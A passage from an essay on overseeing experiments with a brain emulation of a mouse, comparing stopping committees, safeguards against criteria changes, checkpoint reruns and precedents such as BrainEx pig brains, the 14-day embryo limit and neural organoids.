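The British *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* protects "any living vertebrate other than man" and living cephalopods, such as octopuses. It treats an animal as alive until its circulation stops permanently or its brain is destroyed, and an emulated mouse has no blood and, in the ordinary sense, no brain. The minister can extend the Act to other invertebrates by order, but that power does not mention software, so protecting an emulation would probably take a new Act of Parliament.

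The US Animal Welfare Act is unlikely to cover an emulated mouse. Its definition of "animal", as published by govinfo, includes various warm-blooded species but excludes mice bred for research, so the federal rule on animal care committees doesn't protect most living laboratory mice either. Those mice depend on Public Health Service policy, which applies to live vertebrates at institutions the Service funds. US rules on human research may not cover an emulated human, because they define a subject as a living individual.

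A laboratory could still voluntarily treat its emulation as if one of these laws applied. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, suggests that something like the "three Rs" of animal research might guide research on some digital minds. The three Rs are replacing animals where possible, reducing their number, and refining methods so they suffer less. He also warns against assuming that what is right for an animal is right for a digital mind, and he does not settle who could stop an experiment.

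### Three arrangements for the mouse run

The simplest choice is to copy drug trials and have a committee that only advises, while the laboratory decides whether to stop. The laboratory knows its software best, pays for the run, and has to explain any failure to its funders. Committee members may speak more freely when their advice isn't binding, and good candidates may be more willing to serve. This arrangement has worked fairly well in medicine for decades.

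An advisory monitoring committee works in drug trials partly because the sponsor is also under pressure from others. A drug company that ignores a warning may receive a clinical hold, lose its ethics approval, or face lawsuits from injured patients, and it needs the regulator's goodwill to sell the drug. A laboratory that ignores a warning about an emulated mouse faces none of this. It could be required to publish any recommendation it rejects and its reasons, but a run at ten times natural speed might end before anyone read them.

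In the second arrangement, a committee vote to stop the run is binding. This takes the decision away from the people who most want the maze results. Institutions already accept this kind of power in animal care committees, even over their own senior scientists.

The main objection to giving a committee the power to stop a run is that outsiders could halt a project they are not accountable for. If they stop it wrongly, the laboratory loses the money and a doctoral student may lose a year's work, but the committee members lose nothing. Their reputations may be damaged if they miss real suffering, so they have a reason to stop runs too often. A sponsor that knows this will try harder to appoint sympathetic members, which could leave a powerful committee less independent than a weak one.

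The laboratory, however, is also only partly accountable, since it answers to funders and employees but not to the mouse. And a committee can be accountable without sharing the costs. The charter could require the committee to give written reasons within a day and let the laboratory appeal to a second panel while the run stays paused. It could also restrict the veto to welfare grounds. The US rule that lets animal care committees suspend research generally bars them from prescribing research methods. The objection is strong against a veto that members can use for any reason, but fairly weak against one that enforces limits the laboratory signed before the run.

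Even a binding vote takes time to arrange. Assembling five people might take four hours, during which the mouse would live through forty.

The third arrangement deals with this by splitting the powers. Any trained observer may pause the run, including the monitor on call, the vet, and the laboratory's technicians and engineers. Only the committee may allow the laboratory to resume the run or delete the emulation. Deletion needs its own permission because nobody can reverse it. Whether the emulation should itself be able to stop the run is a separate question about consent.

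The argument for this split is that a mistaken pause does much less harm than a missed or late one, which could leave the mouse in distress for days. Suppose that observers mistakenly pause a three-day run once every real day and that the committee takes four hours to lift each pause. The run then takes three and a half days. If pausing does no harm in itself, the mouse doesn't experience the delay.

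A technician may not dare to pause an experiment that belongs to the person who writes their references. In Rennes, formal authority to withhold a dose was not enough. The software could therefore show the committee who paused the run without showing the laboratory, although in a team of four everyone will probably guess. An observer might also abuse the power to pause a run, for instance to delay a rival. The committee, not the laboratory, should be able to remove such a person from the list.

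The committee could also delay a run indefinitely. If its members can't agree on whether to resume after a pause, the emulation could sit in storage for years without anyone having decided to stop it. On US animal care committees, the chair can assign a routine proposal to one qualified member for approval, but any member can insist on a full meeting. The mouse run's committee could use the same procedure after an obvious software fault. For anything else, the charter could give the committee two working days to decide, after which the run stays paused and a reserve panel takes over.

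For an emulated mouse, the split arrangement looks clearly better than the other two. It lets whoever is watching make the urgent decision and leaves the decisions that can wait to people with no stake in the experiment. An advisory committee might be enough for a program of fly models that nobody expects to suffer much, provided the laboratory still lets observers pause a run.

### Control of the hardware and copies

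Any of these arrangements could fail if the laboratory carries on with the run. A drug company would find it hard to continue a stopped trial in secret, since it needs hospitals, pharmacists and patients. Living mice have to be kept in buildings that inspectors can enter. But an emulated mouse would need one to two terabytes of memory, which could fit on a portable drive, and somebody could restart a copy on suitable hardware anywhere.

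The software could require a new digital permit from the committee every five simulated days and pause if none arrived. Stopping would then be the default, which it was not in Rennes. The laboratory could also encrypt every checkpoint so that restarting one required both its own key and the committee's. The committee's key could be divided among its five members so that any three could use it, and one lost password would not destroy the emulation.

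A determined laboratory could get around these controls. The emulation's state is readable in the computer's memory while it runs, and the engineers who wrote the permit check can write a version without it. It would be more reliable to run the emulation on another institution's hardware, such as a university computing centre that has agreed to follow the committee's orders and log every copy that leaves. The laboratory would lose some convenience and have to trust the centre with valuable data. Contracts could also set penalties for unpermitted runs, and funders and journals could refuse work that comes from them.

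These measures would catch haste and carelessness better than fraud. They would still be worth having, because the failure in Rennes was a dose that staff gave on schedule, not a secret experiment. Even with these measures, a committee could authorise a deletion but never fully confirm it, because nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone.

### Fly brains at home

Outside laboratories, even this much control is absent. In September 2026, a few days after the complete map of the male fruit fly's nervous system came out, people began connecting it to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) takes its examples from the developers' posts on X. On 6 September, the software engineer Alex Wormuth wrote that he was training a fly brain to play the shooting game Doom. The next day, Jessica Paquette posted a video of a similar project, in which Mario jumps and repeatedly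 bumps into walls. She published the code and wrote that an AI model, GPT Astra, had produced all of it.

The developers did not need anyone's permission. Januszewski and Jain had announced that anyone could explore and download the map, and Janelia, the research campus that led the project, offers the data and tools free to researchers worldwide. The posts do not show that the programs behave much like a fly. The programs combine a real wiring diagram with simplified neurons, and the developers themselves chose how to translate between the game and the brain.

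*A real fly brain · in your browser · no install*, by the independent researcher Ahmet Barış Günaydın, describes a simulation of 139,255 brain neurons and 23,188 nerve cord neurons that runs in an ordinary web browser. Günaydın is unusually frank about how much it leaves out. The brain and nerve cord come from two different flies, so no real wiring joins them. To link them, the program multiplies the recent firing rates of certain brain neurons by a constant that Günaydın chose and feeds the result to the matching neurons in the nerve cord. The stepping rhythm is hand-coded. In the default view, the program moves the body directly; when the wiring controls the body instead, the fly pivots on the spot and hardly gets anywhere. There is no neuromodulation, and the simulation runs slower than real time.

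A program like this gives little reason to worry about suffering, and it would make no sense to appoint a committee for every person who runs one in a browser. Wormuth's project is slightly more interesting because it stimulates two dopamine cells of a type called PPL101, as a training signal, whenever the player takes damage in Doom. In living flies, cells of this type help the animal learn to avoid things that were paired with punishment. Learning and a response to injury are the features that would justify an independent monitor in a laboratory, and Wormuth, a hobbyist, tried to add a version of both within three days of the map's release. The stimulation doesn't show that the simulated fly learns, let alone that it feels punished.

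In a home experiment, one person holds all four powers. The publisher of the data could withdraw it, but not the copies people already have. Günaydın's page sends about 300 megabytes to each new visitor's browser, which stores them. It also creates replay links, and anyone who opens one reruns the same simulation with the same keystrokes and the same brain. If a future model could suffer, each person who opened such a link would repeat the suffering.

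A committee's authority over a mouse emulation would have to apply before anyone released a working checkpoint, because anyone with enough hardware could then run it and no committee could recall it. Releasing a wiring map alone is much less of a concern, because somebody would still have to work out how the neurons behave, and open maps are useful to other neuroscientists. Laboratories that want others to check their results will object to keeping checkpoints private, with good reason, since secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to notice distress that the laboratory had missed. They could instead let outside scientists examine the emulation on the host's computers, under the same rules on pausing and resuming, and ask the committee's permission before publishing a copy.

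## How criteria are kept from changing after results are seen

A laboratory that can't overrule the committee may still be able to change what counts as too much distress. Suppose the marker appears in hours 5, 15 and 20 of the mouse run. Under the 10% rule, the likelihood ratio reaches 29 at hour 20, well over the limit of 10, and the run stops. Any of these changes would let it continue:

- The laboratory raises the limit to 100.
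- It decides that a sign must last ten minutes to count. The one in hour 15 lasted eight, so that hour becomes clear and the ratio falls to 5.4.
- It deletes the reading for hour 15 as a probable logging fault, and the ratio falls to 5.9.
- It discards the run, reloads the first checkpoint and begins again with a ratio of 1.

Each change could be reasonable, since brief signs may mean nothing and logging software does fail. But nobody, including the person who proposes the change, can be sure that anyone would have suggested it if the ratio had been 3.

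Pre-specification means writing down, before anyone sees results, what the researchers will measure, how they will analyse it, and which results will lead to which decision. The results can't have influenced a plan written this way, though the plan may still be bad.

### Safeguards in clinical trials

Agreeing on a charter before the committee first sees results prevents it from choosing a stopping limit to suit the figures. The FEAST committee had no agreed limit for harm, so it had to choose one after seeing the deaths. However, a sponsor and a committee could still rewrite a charter unnoticed if nobody else has a copy. Public registration makes such changes harder to hide. Researchers post a trial's main features, including its outcomes, on a dated public site such as ClinicalTrials.gov, and outsiders can compare the entry with what the researchers later publish.

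An investigator who is blinded to which treatment is ahead can't know which change to the criteria would favour it. According to the ICH draft on adaptive designs, knowledge of accumulating data can affect behaviour in ways that are "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for". The independent statistician who prepares the committee's reports has to see the data, so the FDA wants that person to have no part in changing the trial. Otherwise the results could influence the design through the statistician.

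Plans also change for good reasons, such as slow recruitment. A dated amendment, with the reason and the old version attached, lets readers check whether a change came before or after anyone saw the results. An amendment would not have prevented the disputed cut-off date for counting heart problems in the VIGOR trial, but readers of the published paper would have known about it.

People who have seen the results by treatment should not redesign the study. According to the FDA's draft, the charter should include this rule. If another trial produces worrying news, the sponsor or steering committee should propose any change, because neither has seen those results. Under the draft, the monitoring committee may still recommend urgent safety changes.

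### How often researchers change outcomes anyway

These safeguards don't always prevent *outcome switching*, which means reporting different outcomes from the planned ones. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, lists several forms, including dropping the main outcome, promoting a secondary outcome to main outcome, and changing the time of measurement.

*Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (Chan et al., 2004) compared 102 trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995 with the resulting articles. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome. On average, a trial's articles gave too little detail to pool the results for 50% of its benefit outcomes and 65% of its harm outcomes. Of the 49 researchers who answered a survey, 42 denied that any outcomes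 had gone unreported, despite clear evidence that some had.

Trial registration was already widespread when *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to declare changes. The articles correctly reported only 76% of the planned main outcomes and included 365 undeclared new ones. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies. The journals published 23 of the letters, none of them in the New England Journal of Medicine or JAMA.

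Goldacre and colleagues counted declared changes as correct reporting. They added two outcomes to their own study near the end and disclosed the additions.

Changes can go unnoticed in registries too, because researchers can update their entries. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined 292 trials from German university medical centres and found that a main outcome changed at some point in 55% of them. In 23% of the trials, the change was major, such as adding or dropping a main outcome. Only 2 of the 161 publications from trials with a change mentioned it. In 14% of the trials, the latest registry entry matched the publication, so the change was visible only in the registry's version history. Covid trials disclosed changes somewhat more often. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19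 randomized controlled trials* found switched main outcomes in 104 of 212 trials, and 16 of those 104 gave a justification.

Few of these changes prove misconduct, and the rates depend on what the researchers count. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), which pooled 70 articles, estimated that 29–37% of studies had a discrepancy in a main outcome. Many of those articles did not record whether the authors had disclosed the discrepancy. Holst and colleagues' reviewers often disagreed about whether a publication matched its registry entry, partly because some publications didn't clearly name a main outcome. Holst and colleagues also found fewer discrepancies among recently registered trials. All of these studies count changes to outcomes, so they don't show how often committees move a stopping limit.

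A public plan seems to be of limited use unless somebody compares it with what happened, and reviewers of scientific papers seldom do. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites a study of 201 preregistered articles (those with a plan registered in advance) in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the registration. Giving reviewers the registration details may not help, since an experiment that did so found no effect on discrepancies between plan and paper.

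### Animal research

Animal research, which is closer to the mouse run, mostly lacks these safeguards. *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence* examined 1,277 Swiss applications to experiment on animals. Only 18.5% named a main outcome, 3.2% mentioned blinding the people who assess the outcome, and 2.4% contained a detailed statistical plan. More than half mentioned none of the seven precautions against bias covered by the study. Some researchers may have taken precautions they didn't describe, but an authority can't hold them to a plan that isn't in the application.

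Registration is rare as well. Kistermann, Strunk and colleagues (2026) report in *Preregistration of Preclinical Animal Studies as a Tool for Refinement* that the two registries dedicated to animal studies held 265 and 262 public entries in May 2026, while ClinicalTrials.gov lists more than 530,000 studies. Researchers often say that registering takes too long, or they haven't heard of the registries. Kistermann and colleagues asked eleven people at their institute to register the same two studies on both websites. The first of the four registrations took about 100 minutes on average and the fourth about 24. Practice may explain only part of the drop, because ten of the eleven did the first on the slower website and the fourth on the faster one. Researchers who fear that rivals will copy their ideas can keep an entry private, for up to five years on the German registry.

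Jeffers, MacLellan and colleagues (2023), in *A call to implement preclinical study registration in animal ethics review*, propose making registration part of the approval that animal experiments already need. That seems more promising than continuing to ask researchers to register voluntarily. Brain emulation experiments have no such approval process, but the committee could make registration a condition of its permits.

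### Who may watch the mouse

Blinding is harder to maintain in the mouse run than in a drug trial. Encrypting the distress readings and sending them only to the committee's side, as proposed earlier, stops an investigator from glancing at the log. But the engineers need the neural activity to keep the emulation working, and the software calculates the distress marker from that activity, so anyone who has the recordings and the marker's definition can work out the readings.

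ICH points out that even in trials where doctors know each patient's treatment, the team can still go without seeing the results summarized by treatment group. With only one mouse, the individual record is also the summary, so the team can't see one without the other. Each time the committee permits the run to continue, the laboratory can also infer that the ratio is still below the limit.

A laboratory could separate the people who look after a run from the people who design the next one, and give the designers only the maze scores until the committee closes the run. This is better than hiding the emulated mouse from everyone in the laboratory, because the technicians who watch it are the people most likely to notice distress and pause the run. A laboratory of four people probably can't divide the work this way, so outside scientists would have to approve its changes.

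### Reruns as hidden looks

When an experiment on an emulated mouse goes badly, researchers can reload a checkpoint and start again with the mouse in the same condition, which is impossible with patients in a clinical trial. If the software uses random noise, as brain models often do, the same mouse with new random numbers will produce a different run.

Each rerun is another chance to get the desired result. If a mouse that learns nothing has a 5% chance of appearing to learn the maze in any one run, ten runs give a 40% chance of at least one apparent success. Reruns can also hide distress. With the weaker marker described earlier, which appears in 5% of a distressed mouse's hours, between a fifth and a quarter of distressing runs reach day 30 without a stop. A laboratory that ran such a protocol five times would have roughly a 70% chance of getting at least one of these runs, and could present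 it as evidence that the protocol is harmless.

Shorter reruns are more dangerous, because they can defeat a good marker. Suppose the marker appears in 10% of a distressed mouse's hours, independently of one another, and the laboratory saves a checkpoint every simulated morning. Whenever the marker appears, someone reloads that morning's checkpoint and tries again. The chance that a distressed mouse gets through 24 hours without the marker is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. On average, it takes

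(1 − 0.9²⁴) / (0.1 × 0.9²⁴) ≈ 115 hours

of simulation to produce one clear day. Thirty clear days take about 3,460 hours, or 144 simulated days. At ten times natural speed, the laboratory would have a spotless 30-day log in about two weeks. The log would omit 114 days of distress and some 346 marked hours.

This can happen without anyone intending it. An engineer who reloads a checkpoint whenever the mouse "gets stuck" could produce much the same log if the mouse tends to be distressed when it gets stuck.

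The remedy is to count every simulated hour, including those the laboratory discards. A rerun should start from the final likelihood ratio of the run it replaces. In the example, the ratio would then cross the limit after about 35 hours on average, as in an uninterrupted run. To keep a laboratory from lowering the ratio in advance with calm practice runs, a rerun could start at 1 whenever the earlier run ended below 1, though this would cause somewhat more false stops.

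Counting every hour requires a register of all runs, including abandoned ones. The scientific literature is too incomplete to serve as one. *Publication rates in animal research* followed 158 completed animal studies at two German university medical centres and found a publication, counting doctoral theses, for only 106. A register entry for an emulation would record the starting checkpoint, the software version, the random numbers, the protocol and how the run ended. The software could write the entry automatically, so the time registration takes, which deters animal researchers, would hardly matter.

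The laboratory may not want rivals to read its protocol before the run. It can instead publish a dated hash of the file, a short code that changes if even a comma in the file changes. It then publishes the file after the run, and anyone can check that the two match. A dishonest laboratory might publish codes for twenty plans and later reveal only the one that fits the results. The register should therefore accept only one plan per run, and the computing centre that hosts the emulation should refuse to start a run without a registered plan. The host could then catch some changes before the emulated mouse experiences anything, whereas in medicine outsiders usually find a switched outcome after publication, if at all.

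### Removing the signs of suffering

Even a complete register won't help if the laboratory changes the mouse so that the marker no longer works. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company, OpenMind, that creates an emulation of a human brain called Emma and prepares her to do useful work. When Emma makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again.

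OpenMind could try to protect Emma by watching for brain states that go with pain in humans and preventing them. Bradley and Saad doubt this would be reliable, because Emma would spend much of her training in states well outside the normal human range, where neuroscience may be unable to identify suffering. The company is also rewarded for preventing the appearance of suffering, whether or not Emma suffers. Building her with a disabled pain centre might reduce her suffering, but Bradley and Saad expect it would also impair her ability to function.

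The case is fictional, so it can't show how real laboratories would behave. But the stopping rule for the mouse run would create the same incentive, because the laboratory would lose its run only if the distress triggered the marker.

Ordinary tuning could produce an emulated mouse that suffers without triggering the stopping rule, even if no one intends to deceive. Suppose engineers try 100 versions of the mouse. In 90, the mouse is distressed and the distress marker works. In five, it is calm. In the other five, it is distressed, but an adjustment has stopped the marker from detecting it. The stopping rule ends nearly all of the first 90 runs, and the engineers keep the versions that finish. About half of the mice they keep are suffering, with no sign of it in the logs.

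Banning all pain-related edits would be a mistake, because some may bring real relief. Sandberg's principle calls for giving an emulated mouse a substitute for painkillers where a living mouse would get them. The difficulty is like telling an anaesthetic from a drug that only paralyses, since an animal given either may lie still during surgery but may feel everything if it is only paralysed.

An edit that brings real relief should change more than one sign. A mouse in less pain might also groom normally, sleep better and go back into the maze more readily. The committee could therefore keep a second marker secret and check whether it improves along with the first. ICH's draft offers a partial precedent, suggesting that sponsors could put the details of some decision rules in a confidential appendix to the committee's charter. Publishing a dated code for the secret marker would keep the committee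 from changing the definition later. Good engineers may still guess what the marker is after the committee rejects a few versions.

The committee could also cause each edited mouse brief, mild pain and check whether the marker responds. This is the most direct test of whether the marker still detects pain, but it requires hurting the mouse. For most edits, it would be better to treat any change to the neurons that produce the marker, or to their main inputs, as a change to the marker. The edit would then need the same approval as a new stopping rule.

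### When a limit may change

Banning all changes would be wrong, because nobody has monitored an emulated mouse before and the first marker will probably be poor. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* calls it a common misconception that preregistration traps researchers in their early decisions. Departing from a plan can improve the research, provided the researchers disclose the change.

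One possible policy for the mouse run would let the committee tighten the stopping rule at any time. Loosening it would have to wait until the run is over, and only people who haven't seen the run's results could approve it. This extends the leniency already given to urgent safety changes in medicine.

Suppose that on day 8 a study of living mice shows that a pattern of interrupted grooming indicates pain. The committee can add this as a second marker at once. If each marker has its own 10% rule, the combined chance of a false stop may approach 20%. Bringing the total back to 10% would mean raising the limit on the first marker, which counts as loosening, so the committee would have to accept the higher chance of a false stop until the run ended. At ten times natural speed, the rest of the run would take about two real days.

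Suppose an investigator reports that the first marker also appears when the mouse is simply running fast. This may be true, or it may be an excuse to change the criteria. The investigator has seen the results, so they can't approve the change, but they could propose it and ask for a test in living mice. Outside scientists who haven't seen the emulation's log would then decide from the living-mouse data. The committee couldn't make this decision because it has seen the log too.

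Some changes are neither clearly tighter nor clearly looser. For example, a replacement marker may catch some kinds of distress that the old one missed and miss others that it caught. The committee should count a change as tightening only if the new rule would stop the run in every case where the old rule would have. Adding a marker meets this condition, but replacing one usually doesn't.

The words "between runs" also leave a loophole. A laboratory could end its run on day 12, obtain a looser limit and restart from the day-12 checkpoint. A run that starts from another run's checkpoint should therefore keep that run's limit. The outside scientists may also guess from a request to change a limit that it was hindering someone's work. They could avoid this by reviewing every limit on fixed dates, whether or not anyone has requested a change.

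The freedom to tighten the limit can also be abused. A member who wants to end the experiment could propose lowering the limit to just below the current ratio. This does little harm if the run only pauses, but the 10% guarantee applies to the original rule, so the committee should record which rule triggered the stop. Otherwise, other laboratories may mistake the committee's caution for evidence of distress.

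If limits are easy to tighten and hard to loosen, they could become so strict over several years that almost no run finishes. Investigators would be right to object, and the outside scientists should be able to relax a limit at their regular reviews when studies of living mice support it. Embryo researchers have long argued over when new knowledge justifies moving their 14-day limit. For the mouse run, it still seems right to make loosening harder than tightening, because investigators can appeal to the reviewers if a limit is too strict, while the mouse has no way to appeal.

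## Precedents: revived pig brains, embryos and neural organoids

A brain emulation experiment may create or restore the being that needs protection, whereas the participants in a drug trial exist before it starts. The same possibility arises in a few other fields, including embryo research and work in which scientists have restarted circulation in the brains of dead pigs or grown pieces of human brain tissue from stem cells. Nobody in these fields can ask the subject how it feels, so the people who set limits have had to choose something else to measure.

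### BrainEx

*Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers, most of them at Yale University, pumped a blood substitute through the brains of pigs that had been dead for four hours. The pigs came from slaughterhouses, and none died for the study. The researchers cut each brain's nerves and connected its main arteries to a machine called BrainEx, which imitates a heartbeat. The fluid it pumps carries oxygen and drugs that protect cells. Over two hours, the team warmed each brain from 25°C to 37°C.

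During six hours on the machine, the brains used oxygen and glucose, their blood vessels widened in response to a drug, and their immune cells reacted to a bacterial toxin. The team then cut slices from three of the brains and tested five neurons, all of which could still fire.

A brain whose cells recover might also recover some awareness and, without a body, have no way to show it. The team therefore watched for global activity, the coordinated electrical signals that a living brain produces across wide areas. They used a grid of 20 electrodes on the brain's upper surface and a commercial monitor of the kind anaesthetists use. If global activity appeared, they planned to give a general anaesthetic, which they kept within reach, or to cool the brain until the recording was flat again.

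This limit is far stricter than a trial's stopping boundary. Any global signal was enough to trigger it, even if the activity was brief and the team had no evidence that the brain was suffering. A false alarm would have disrupted their work fairly little, because they were studying cells and blood vessels, which didn't require the brain to be awake.

The recordings stayed flat, so the team never had to carry out its plan. The experiment lasted six hours because that was the longest useful comparison with brains pumped with an ordinary salt solution, not because of welfare concerns. By six hours, the flow in those comparison brains had stopped and the tissue was swollen and badly damaged. The brains on the BrainEx fluid still had good flow when the team ended the experiment.

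Ending at six hours also made it less likely that the limit would be tested. In earlier experiments, some cats and macaques recovered electrical activity after an hour without blood flow to the brain, and the activity took longer to return after longer interruptions. Six hours may have been too short for it to return after a four-hour interruption.

The fluid also affected the test because it contained drugs that block neuronal activity. The five neurons that fired did so only after the team washed these drugs out of the slices. The flat recordings might therefore mean that four hours without oxygen had destroyed the brain's ability to coordinate its neurons, or that the drugs were suppressing the neurons' activity. Vrselja and colleagues acknowledge that the drugs may have dampened global activity and say it is uncertain whether their method could restore it.

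Blocking activity with drugs from the start protects the brain better than waiting for a signal, because the brain could be aware briefly before someone gives the anaesthetic. But it also makes the flat recordings poor evidence of what would happen without the drugs. The electrodes covered only the upper surface of the brain, and some neuroscientists think that basic feelings arise in deeper structures. Cutting the nerves kept pain signals from reaching the brain, but a brain might not need incoming signals to feel fear or confusion.

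Nobody outside the laboratory could enforce the limit. The university's environmental health and safety committee approved the work. The team also consulted Yale's animal care committee and bioethicists, and the conclusion was that the animal care committee did not need to oversee the experiment because it involved no live animals. This is a normal reading of the American rules, but it assumed that the brain would not regain something it had lost at death, and that possibility was what made the experiment ethically difficult. Whether the work involved a live animal might have been less obvious under the British definition, which depends partly on whether circulation has stopped permanently.

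In practice, the same people set the limit, monitored the electrodes and controlled the anaesthetic. To their credit, they published the plan and called for more extensive ethical review of any experiment that deliberately sustains global activity in such a brain.

Vrselja later co-founded Bexorg, a company that uses the technology to test drugs on donated human brains. Researchers can do much of that kind of work while the neurons are quiet. That includes tracing long-range connections and measuring how drugs spread through brain tissue, which Vrselja and colleagues had already suggested as uses for BrainEx. A company that wanted to know whether a drug improved memory would have to give up the protection of keeping the neurons quiet.

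An emulation laboratory faces a similar choice. To check whether one circuit matches recordings from living mice, it could run that circuit alone or keep the rest of the brain silent, which would leave little for a committee to monitor. But an emulated mouse needs an active brain to learn a maze, and under BrainEx's limit that run would end within its first simulated second.

### The 14-day limit on embryos

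Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* traces the limit on embryo research to a committee of inquiry that began work in 1982, when in vitro fertilisation was new. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired the committee. Its 1984 report proposed a limit of 14 days, which Parliament made law in 1990. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) explains that nobody in the UK may grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or after the *primitive streak* appears, if that comes first. The primitive streak is a line of cells that marks where the body's head-to-tail axis will form.

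Warnock admitted that the 14-day limit was somewhat arbitrary, though the committee had not chosen it at random. She wanted a clear limit, and "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). People could also record the number of days and inspect those records. An embryo has no nervous system at that stage, so the regulator can enforce the limit without deciding what an embryo feels.

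The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses all research on human embryos in the UK. It can't license anyone to exceed the limit, and exceeding it is a crime. This makes the rule much stronger than any protection the pig brains had. For about 25 years, however, the rule stopped nobody, because no one could keep an embryo alive in a dish long enough to reach the limit.

That changed in 2016, when teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days. The embryos still seemed to be developing, The Verge Today reported, but the researchers destroyed them to comply with the 14-day limit. No US federal law sets such a limit, so at Rockefeller, in New York, scientific guidelines were enough. The same report quotes a commentary published alongside the studies, in which the bioethicist Insoo Hyun and two colleagues observed that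 the limit had worked partly because it was so hard to break, and urged people to reconsider it.

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research, though British law did not change. Many universities, funders and journals follow the society's guidelines. The society called for public discussion and said that specialised committees could consider individual projects where local law and public opinion supported them, but it did not set a new maximum.

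In November 2024 the HFEA recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to grow embryos for up to 28 days. According to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, confirmed that the law would also have to drop or change its reference to the primitive streak. The HFEA had heard from people who oppose all embryo research and from others who wanted more work on the first 14 days before any extension, but decided that the case for change was stronger.

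On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, went slightly further and recommended a maximum of 30 days. The two extra days would give researchers more scope to study the closing of the neural tube, which later becomes the brain and spinal cord, and the early formation of organs. Anyone wanting to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a time limit for their specific project, which the HFEA would write into the licence and enforce.

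The limit remains 14 days, and only Parliament can change it. The government may not be in a hurry. According to an opinion piece in PoliticsHome, the government had yet to respond formally to reforms that the HFEA proposed in 2023.

Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, thinks scientists accepted the 14-day limit while it did not restrict their work. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she points out that they began to call for an extension when growing embryos past 14 days started to look feasible. She doubts that the limit was ever a moral constraint, and suggests it may only have reflected what the public would accept. She also objects that the scientists who promise medical benefits stand to gain most directly from an extension. She thinks earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated.

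Supporters of extending the 14-day limit see the change as an open revision made for good reasons. The Nuffield Council's review took evidence from other countries and held a public dialogue that included a citizens' summit of 110 people. Norah Fogarty of King's College London argues that to understand miscarriage and congenital conditions, researchers need to study the stages of development at which they arise, which means going beyond 14 days. The proposals are public, each names a new maximum, and elected politicians will decide. The British limit hasn't changed in the ten years since scientists first came close to it.

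The timing clearly fits Smajdor's account, but it is weak evidence on its own, because people rarely have a reason to reconsider a limit that isn't stopping any research. The reasons for the change are more revealing, since the case for a 30-day limit rests mainly on what researchers could learn and whom that might help, and nobody has discovered that a 20-day-old embryo matters less than Warnock's committee assumed.

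Greater research value may be a legitimate reason to extend the limit for embryos. The 14-day limit was a compromise between the value of research and respect for the embryo, and it can reasonably shift when the research becomes more valuable. But research value would be a bad reason to loosen a limit that protects a subject from suffering. A laboratory can always find something more to learn from running a mouse emulation for longer, but that would not reduce the mouse's distress. Emulation researchers should therefore copy Britain's process for reconsidering its limit, with a named maximum and a decision by outsiders, but not its grounds for changing the limit.

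Applying the 14-day limit on embryo research to an emulated mouse would give it much less protection. The limit works for embryos because it stops research before they have a brain. An emulation of an adult mouse starts with whatever capacity for suffering it will have, so a time limit can shorten any suffering but not prevent it. At ten times natural speed, 14 simulated days would pass in under 34 hours.

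### Neural organoids

A neural organoid is a ball of living human brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells, usually to study how the brain develops or what goes wrong in disease. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, published in May 2026, says that most are about the size of a lentil and contain several million cells. They have no blood vessels, so cells in the middle die if the ball grows more than a few millimetres across. Still, researchers have kept some alive for five years. They can also fuse several organoids into an *assembloid*, in which signals pass from one type of brain tissue to another, or transplant an organoid into an animal's brain.

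In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and journalists met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to oversee research on human neural organoids. Geneticists had met there 50 years earlier to consider the safety of recombinant DNA. The 2025 meeting's report, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, came out in September 2026. According to the report, today's organoids are unlikely to be sentient because they lack the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that many scientists think consciousness requires in mammals, and because they can't sense anything or act on it unless researchers transplant them. But some contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, and many researchers now think bees may be sentient.

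Neuron counts are a poor guide to how much concern an organoid warrants. The largest organoids have at least six times as many neurons as the complete map of the fruit fly's nervous system. A living fly still gives more reason for concern because its neurons, unlike an organoid's, are organised to find food and avoid injury.

Hardly any limits yet apply to research on organoids in a dish. Britain's Human Tissue Act 2004 doesn't cover material that scientists create from human cells outside the body. In its guidelines, the stem cell society asks researchers only to report this research, however complex the organoid. When organoids are transplanted into animals, the usual animal welfare rules protect the host. But participants at Asilomar saw a gap, because animal care committees assume that a species' mental capacities stay the same, and a transplant might change them.

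The Nuffield Council on Bioethics considers legislation premature, because organoids model only parts of the brain and are not similar enough to real brains to need protection now. It wants the government to keep this under review and to prepare ways of bringing new biotechnologies under regulation when the need arises. It recommends that research institutions keep records of all their organoid work and that a multidisciplinary alliance write guidance for local ethics bodies. It would also like tissue banks, institutions and regulators to discuss how to collect the records in one place, but sees no obvious organisation to hold them.

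At Asilomar, one working group made the same complaint more bluntly: "We don't know how much neural organoid research is being done." The Asilomar Conference wants an international system to follow publications, conferences and funding, advise local committees and involve the public. Participants suggested several things to track:

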